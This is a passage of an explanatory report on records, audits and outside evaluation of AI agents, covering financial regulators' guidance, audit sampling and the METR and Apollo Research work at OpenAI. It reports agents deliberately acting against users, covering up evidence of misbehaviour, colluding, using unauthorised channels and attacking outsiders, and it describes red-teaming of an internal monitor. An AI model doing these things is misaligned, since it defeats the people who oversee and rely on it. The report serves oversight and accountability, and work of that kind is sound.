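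Following the advice on narrow access also helps trace responsibility. Almazora reports that criminals increasingly steal brokers' logins to the platforms of clearing firms, which process and settle trades. One such login gives access to every account the broker handles. An agent using the same login could reach all of those accounts too. A separate login, limited to the accounts the agent needs, would confine its errors to those accounts and identify it in the platform's records.

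### Checkpoints and records for individual actions

Singapore has published more specific but voluntary guidance on agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI for organisations in any industry. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the January 22 announcement from the responsible ministry, MDDI, calls the framework the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world.

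FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* describes two parts of the framework that bear on the licence case. Companies should choose suitable tasks for agents and limit the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data. They should also make people "meaningfully accountable" by defining significant checkpoints where a person has to approve what the agent does.

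A checkpoint defined in advance is useful evidence because the company can't redefine it after an incident. If the purchasing company had written in January that every change of bank details needed approval, investigators could look for an approval of account 4471, and its absence would be a clear failure. If the company had only a general policy of human oversight, it could point to the clerk's approval of the amount and say this was the check it intended.

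The clerk could still approve the new account without looking at it. IMDA seems to recognise this problem. Its May 20, 2026 update added practices and case studies on automation bias, multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The last two topics also fit the licence case, especially if the second agent belonged to a different company.

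MAS gave more detail on individual actions in an information paper of July 3, 2026. The paper proposes a framework called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). SAFR covers what an agent has authority to do, how the firm assesses a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and what records the firm keeps for reviewing and correcting the action.

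In the licence case, this could work as follows:

1. The company gives the agent authority to pay renewals of up to €20,000 to accounts in the supplier database.
2. The second agent asks to pay account 4471. Before the payment goes out, separate software looks for the account in the database, doesn't find it and holds the payment.
3. The company stores the request, the limits in force, the result of the check and any later decision to release the payment.

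These records would show the attempted payment and why it was stopped. They would be much easier to review than a full transcript because they compare what the agent tried to do with what it was allowed to do. They would not explain why the agent chose the account.

MAS states that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what MAS will do next. So a vendor that offers "SAFR compliance" is not offering a way to meet a legal requirement. MAS may still adopt rules for agents later. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

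### Who answers for the agent's acts

An Australian parliamentary committee wants to prevent companies from answering complaints by blaming the agent. According to Neely, Recommendation 22 of the committee's final report, presented to parliament on November 24, 2026, is for laws that can hold people and companies accountable for tasks they hand to agents.

This proposal leaves the hardest questions to whoever drafts the law. In the licence case, the manager, the clerk, the head of procurement and the purchasing company all had some responsibility for the payment, and the proposal doesn't divide that responsibility among them. It also doesn't settle whether a company would be liable for every mistake its agent made or only for those that reasonable care would have prevented.

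The answer would affect which records matter. If the company were liable however careful it had been, the supplier would only have to prove that the invoice was unpaid. The company would need its records mainly to recover the loss from someone else, such as the firm that sold it the agent. If the company were liable only when careless, it would want records that showed the supplier and the court how it had limited the agent, tested its clerks and checked new accounts.

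Neely describes a suggestion from ValiDATA AI, which made a submission to the committee, for what to have in place before an agent acts: identity, authority, constraints, evidence and recourse. Companies may easily forget recourse because it doesn't help them reconstruct anything. In the licence case, it could mean giving the supplier a contact who has the power to correct the missing payment.

In Neely's view, a company needs proper records of authority once an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. He would not demand as much for an agent that summarises documents or books meetings. The purchasing agent spends money, so a chat log would not be enough.

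### The licence payment at a bank, a broker and a retailer

Suppose the licence fraud happens in June 2027, after OSFI's guideline takes effect. The table compares what three companies would have to produce if each ran the same two agents. It covers only demands from the documents discussed above.

| Evidence | Bank in Canada | Broker in the United States | Ordinary retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry for the agent | Expected | Recording model versions suggested | No specific demand |
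| Review and approval before use | Expected, with an independent reviewer | Formal review and approval suggested | No specific demand |
| System for supervising the agent's work | Expected, through monitoring and escalation | **Required** by Rule 3110 | No specific demand |
| Prompts, outputs and actions | No log of each action specified | Suggested | No specific demand |
| Human checkpoints | Other controls considered for autonomous models | Suggested | Voluntary, if it follows IMDA's framework |
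| Plan or authority to stop the agent | Contingency plan expected | Clear authority suggested | No specific demand |

The bank would first have to account for its decisions to use the agent by showing that it knew about the agent, rated its risk, had it independently reviewed and approved it for particular tasks. If the bank's inventory didn't include the agent's new ability to make payments, the bank would have a problem with OSFI even if it recovered the €18,400.

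The broker would start with its supervisory system, which the rule requires. It would produce the written procedures, the names of the people responsible, and the alerts and reviews from before the fraud. FINRA would probably also ask why an agent had access to a payment system at all. The broker's prompt and output logs would help it answer, although FINRA has only suggested keeping them.

The retailer has no financial supervisor, and nothing in the table requires it to prepare. But a court, an auditor or its insurer might still ask for the same records. The retailer may need almost as much evidence as the broker, but it might not find out until after its software has deleted the logs.

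### Where the demands agree and differ

OSFI, FINRA and MAS all leave responsibility with the firm that uses the AI, including AI from a vendor. OSFI and MAS also explicitly allow firms to do less where the risk is lower. The firm's own risk rating is therefore important evidence, because the firm uses it to justify any records it didn't keep.

They differ most in force and in what they want recorded.

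| Source | Status | Date | Main subject of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding rule | In force | How the firm supervises its business |
| OSFI's Guideline E-23 | Supervisory expectation | From May 1, 2027 | The firm's decisions about each model |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectation | From October 7, 2027 | Responsibility for AI risks and how firms manage them |
| FINRA's advice on agents | Voluntary guidance | December 2025 and December 2026 | Access, activity and human review |
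| IMDA's framework | Voluntary guidance | Updated May 20, 2026 | Limits on agents and human checkpoints |
| SAFR | Proposal | July 3, 2026 | Authority and checks for each action |
| Australia's Recommendation 22 | Proposal | November 24, 2026 | None specified |

The more closely a document deals with individual actions, the less binding it is. The binding rule doesn't mention agents, while SAFR, which comes closest to describing the records that would have exposed the licence fraud, is not even a supervisory expectation. This may be deliberate, since general rules on supervision are easier to keep up to date than rules about tool calls. But it means each firm must work out which records of an agent's actions it needs.

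The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems between two and 15 days to report a serious incident. In its guideline, OSFI asks banks to share problems promptly with the people concerned but doesn't set a number of days. Neither OSFI's guideline nor FINRA's 2026 advice on AI sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch.

A financial group with a bank in Canada and a broker in the United States could meet many of these demands with one set of records if it linked its agent inventory to its logs. The log entry for each tool call would include the agent's inventory number and version. An investigator who found the payment to account 4471 could then look up who had approved that version, for which uses and with what known weaknesses. A supervisor could also pick an agent from the inventory and ask to see every payment it made in March.

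## How auditors test the evidence

When a supervisor asks for every payment an agent made in March, the company compiles the list, so somebody has to check that it is complete and that people authorised the payments on it. Outsiders examine AI agents in at least four ways, which support different conclusions, though companies tend to call any such check an "audit".

| Examination | Question | Possible conclusion in the licence case | What it leaves open |
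|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of controls | Did particular controls work over a stated period? | Clerks approved the agents' payments as the company's rules required, with few exceptions | Whether the rules were good enough |
| Certification of a management system | Does the company manage AI in the way a standard requires? | The company has procedures for assessing and reviewing AI risks, and uses them | How one agent behaved |
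| Incident investigation | What happened in this case, and why? | The second agent took the account number from an email | How often similar errors happen |
| Assessment of a model's behaviour | What does the model tend to do under test conditions? | The model usually trusts new bank details in an email | What the agent did on the day |

A company can pass an audit of controls and still lose €18,400, because its rules may require only that a clerk approve each payment.

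Auditors also state how much assurance they offer. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that the controls worked in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only finding nothing to suggest otherwise. A supplier that advertises an "independent audit" may have received either level of assurance.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

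ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires the organisation to assess AI risks and effects on people, run internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct problems. An outside certification body checks whether the organisation does this. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

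The organisation defines which activities the certificate covers. A software company might certify the development of its main product and leave out the AI purchasing agent that its procurement department uses. The standard's list of controls includes one on event logs, but an organisation can exclude controls it considers unnecessary if it gives its reasons.

Even if the certificate covers the purchasing agent, the certification body may never have examined the agent, because certifiers look at only a sample of the organisation's activities. If they did examine it, they would check that the company had assessed the agent's risks and acted on the results, but they would not normally trace its payments. The company could therefore hold a valid, properly issued certificate on the day of the fraud.

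The certificate is still some evidence that the company had a process for finding and fixing weaknesses. A supplier or insurer can learn more by asking for its scope, the list of excluded controls, the date of the last visit and any faults the certifier found, and by asking whether the certifier examined this particular agent.

### Enough evidence of the right kind

International auditing standards require evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Its quality depends on whether it is relevant to the claim and how reliable its source is.

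A large quantity of evidence can't make up for poor quality. The purchasing company might produce 10,000 unaltered approval records. They are relevant to whether somebody clicked "approve", but hardly relevant to whether somebody compared the account numbers.

Reliability depends partly on how the auditor obtained the evidence. A statement sent directly by the bank is more reliable than a spreadsheet the company exported from its accounting software, because the company had no chance to remove entries from the statement. Documents are usually more reliable than memory. An auditor who watches the approval screen load a payment learns more than one who reads the manual, although people may behave differently when an auditor is watching.

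### One date or a whole period

Suppose the company introduces a rule that someone must phone the supplier before the first payment to any new account. An auditor can test the rule's design as of a single date by reading the rule, checking that the payment tool enforces it, and following one payment through the process. This shows whether the rule could work if people followed it.

To test whether a check on payments, such as a confirmation call, worked all year, the auditor has to look at payments from throughout the year. Auditors call this testing operating effectiveness. The person who makes the calls may have been on leave in August, or somebody may have switched off the check during a busy week in December.

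SOC 2 reports, which American accountants prepare on technology suppliers' controls, come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date, so it gives a buyer no evidence about later dates. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period.

Auditors often need to test an ordinary automated check only once or twice, because the same program with the same settings should give the same result all year. They also need evidence that nobody changed the program. Testing so few times is much less safe when a language model does the checking, because its answers can vary and its provider may update it. The auditor would need to test each version the company used several times.

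### Tracing payments in both directions

An audit of the purchasing agent's payments could work like this:

1. The auditor gets a list of the year's outgoing payments directly from the bank.
2. The auditor selects some of them at random.
3. For each one, the auditor looks for a tool call with the same amount and account number, the approval, the originating request, and the grant of authority in force that day.
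4. The auditor also checks that the account belonged to the supplier named in the request.
5. The auditor draws a second sample, this time from requests, using managers' sent messages and the list of scheduled jobs.
6. For each request, the auditor looks for the payment on the bank's list and asks the supplier whether the money arrived.

Tracing in each direction finds different faults. Tracing back from payments finds those made without a proper request or approval. It can't find requests that the agent ignored, because those requests have no payment to trace. Tracing forward from requests finds missing and duplicate payments, but not payments that nobody requested.

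| Fault | Back from payments | Forward from requests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays by company card without any request | Found, if the bank's list covers the card | Missed |
| The agent never carries out a request | Missed | Found |
| The agent pays one request twice | Easily missed, since each payment leads to a valid request | Found |
| The log omits a payment that a manager requested | Found | Missed, since the payment is on the bank's list and the supplier received it |
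| An unrequested payment leaves an account that the auditor doesn't know about | Missed | Missed |

The €18,400 payment shows why step 4 is so important. An auditor who traces the payment backwards finds a matching tool call, an approval from the clerk and a request from a manager with a €20,000 limit, and would pass it if they checked only that each of these existed. Tracing the manager's request forwards shows that the supplier still hasn't received the money.

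The source of the second sample also matters, because a sample drawn from the agent's own log could never include a request that the software lost before logging it.

Auditors can test oversight the same way. They can pick payments that clerks refused and check the bank's list for any that went out anyway, perhaps after the agent resubmitted the request in a different form.

### How many payments to check

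Suppose the auditor traces 59 randomly chosen payments and finds that all of them had the required approval. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can miss failures. To find how high it could plausibly be, let p be the share of all payments without approval. The chance that n random payments all have approval is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

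(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor samples 59 payments at random and finds that all were approved, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all payments lacked approval. If exactly 5% lacked approval, a sample of 59 would contain no failures only 0.95⁵⁹ of the time, or about 4.8%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 payments without a failure. When a sample has no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of payments sampled.

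One failure in 59 payments raises the upper limit to about 7.8%. The auditor would need to test 93 payments and find no more than one failure to bring it back to 5%.

A limit of 5% means that the sample can't rule out a failure rate that high, not that 5% of payments probably failed. If the company made 10,000 payments in the year, almost 500 could have been unapproved. Whether that is acceptable depends on the sums involved and on what other controls would catch.

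### Where random samples fail

The calculation assumes that the auditor picks cases at random and recognises every failure in the sample. It also puts a limit only on the overall failure rate, and the sample is unlikely to catch a rare but expensive failure. If one of the 10,000 payments went to a fraudster, a sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including it, and a sample of 299 has a 3% chance.

Failures may also be clustered. Suppose a software update disabled the account check for one afternoon, and the agent made 40 payments without it. A random sample of 59 from the whole year would miss all 40 about 79% of the time. The resulting limit on the year's average failure rate would still be correct, but it wouldn't reveal that the rate that afternoon was 100%. If the auditor saved time by taking all 59 payments from three days, the calculation wouldn't apply, because payments from the same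 day tend to succeed or fail together.

Concealment is harder to deal with because an approval forged by an agent or an employee counts as a success, so 299 forged approvals produce the same 1% limit as 299 genuine ones. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, argued in an October 2026 post in its *Updates* that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

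Auditors can reduce these problems by combining random samples with full and targeted checks. Software can compare all 10,000 account numbers with the supplier database in seconds, and this check would have found the payment to account 4471. The auditor can then examine every payment that went to a new account, fell just under an approval limit or was made soon after an update. Random samples remain useful for checks that need a person's judgement, such as whether a clerk had enough information to decide.

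Auditors can also test a control by attacking it. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic had also found several. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even if it has rarely been exploited. Finding no vulnerabilities in three weeks would have been weaker evidence that the system was secure, since someone else might have found one with more time.

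### Whether anyone can audit a model's behaviour

These methods need a claim precise enough to be disproved, such as "a clerk approved every payment". Claims about a model's behaviour are often vaguer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI developers' safety is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on a safety benchmark only because training taught it to do well on benchmarks. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face inquiry, but wrote in a personal capacity.

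One response is to get developers to make better claims. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. The proposal draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

In November 2026, Apollo Research began an assessment of this kind at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will test, in which "subversion" means covertly working against the developer's intentions:

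- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are much more specific than "our model is safe", but some are harder to test than others. A single clear example from OpenAI's records would disprove the third. Supporting it requires a thorough search of complete records and a way to recognise subversion that the model has tried to hide. The fourth claim is about what would happen, so Apollo Research can't settle it by searching past records alone.

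### What METR asked for after the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, METR proposed how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR wants companies to record these incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. It did not regard the intrusion as a one-off, because it had already documented 44 incidents across several major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

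The proposal has two groups of questions. The first covers what the agents did:

- Which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active?
- How did their reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people or collude with each other?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

The second group of questions covers the cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

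A transcript is enough to answer some questions in the first group but almost none in the second, so METR asked for extensive access. The table compares its requests with the access its team had a few weeks later in the Hugging Face inquiry.

| Access requested in July | Reason | What the team had in August |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | To reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the activity |
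| Complete transcripts or test environments | To reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, after two requests for more |
| Interviews with staff | To learn what the records omit | Conversations with OpenAI staff |
| AI searches of the training data | To count similar incidents during training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove part of the training data (ablations) | To measure the effect of that part on behaviour | None reported |

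METR described the experiments in the last row as helpful for an especially thorough investigation, not as a minimum. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested publishing narrower findings first. The August inquiry was one of these narrower investigations. It could establish a good deal about what the agents did and how they reasoned, but it was unlikely to trace their behaviour to a training run.

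Computing capacity is easy to overlook in such requests. The team used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days on site, and METR says OpenAI's unusually high usage limits let it analyse so much text quickly. With an ordinary customer's limits, the team might have had access to the same transcripts but left most of them unread.

### Assessing models before release

An inquiry after an incident comes too late to prevent it, and a test just before release may cover the wrong model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Companies may use a model internally long before they release it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which outsiders can't see by prompting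 the model.

In October 2026, METR went beyond past incidents and proposed assessments of the controls that companies use on their own agents. It has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI.

OpenAI signed agreements for a first round of such work on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. As Mowshowitz reports, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR's access includes:

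- checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training
- transcripts from training and testing
- records from the systems that monitor the run for misbehaviour.

Investigators can compare checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared. If the tenth saved copy never attacks outsiders and the eleventh often does, they know which part of training to examine. They can use the transcripts to help determine whether training rewarded the attacks, and the monitoring records to check whether the company's own systems detected them. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring.

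Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will have selected checkpoints and training data, as well as the tools and computing capacity to run its own tests.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic had made that pledge first, and in October Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the company was giving METR such access.

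A four-month project may also miss what happens after it ends. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' behaviour. The paper also recommends a clear route for raising urgent concerns, since an evaluator who discovers a dangerous model shouldn't have to wait for the next quarterly report.

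### How independent was the Hugging Face inquiry?

Readers have to judge whether the company influenced the findings, whatever access evaluators get. The Hugging Face inquiry shows several ways this could happen.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. In a conference talk, OpenAI described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and a compromise of its own systems that continued after July 13. Redwood Research says both matters were outside the investigation. The investigation team also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm the claims in the report or the talk. A reader could easily assume that an "independent investigation" published on the same day had endorsed the company's account.

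OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The team's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the team paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't check this, but METR is risking its reputation by saying it. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone.

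METR took no fee. It is funded mainly by donations, doesn't accept money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. In this respect it is more independent than an ordinary financial auditor, whom the audited company pays. It does accept free computing credits, but the $400,000 in credits was small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments it had raised in the previous six months.

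Depending on a company for access is probably a bigger problem than depending on it for money. In many countries, the law gives financial auditors a right to a company's records. METR has no such right, so a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

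Critics objected that the investigators couldn't experiment on the model behind about 95% of the activity and relied on the other model involved to read the evidence. The investigators had disclosed both limits. They argue that the work was still worth doing because bringing outsiders in early has great value and OpenAI shared much more data when they asked for it. The inquiry produced facts that OpenAI might never have published, but both limits still apply to its findings.

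Redaction terms vary widely between projects:

| Project | What the company can remove | What the evaluators can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Whether important information is missing |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Any part, or the whole review | That Anthropic made no redactions |
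| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

The second row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic didn't use its veto over publication, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic reviewed their text. But if a company does block a review, the public may never learn of it, and no published statement can solve that problem. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could test its reasoning but not the facts behind it. They agreed to the work before Anthropic offered wider access, and they expect different terms in future.

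A company can also influence the result of an evaluation by choosing who conducts it and who receives the findings. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. This arrangement may improve the models without giving outsiders much evidence about them.

### What staff may tell evaluators

Employees often know where the useful records are and which ones are missing, but they may be unsure how much they are allowed to say.

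A company has legitimate reasons to control how employees share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited. But if employees who fear punishment for saying too much report no problems, the evaluator can't easily tell whether they know of none or are afraid to speak.

Before an assessment begins, the company could state in writing what employees may discuss with the evaluators and through which channels, and promise not to punish honest answers within those limits. The evaluators could publish these rules and report whether a manager or lawyer attended the interviews.

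Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers a later stage, when evaluators want to publish what employees told them. Apollo Research can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Auditors also look for other evidence before relying on what an employee tells them, but here the company under assessment can decide whether to confirm a statement. Evaluators can still use the conversation as a lead. For example, if an employee mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week in May, they could look for the gap in the monitoring records and base their finding on those records.
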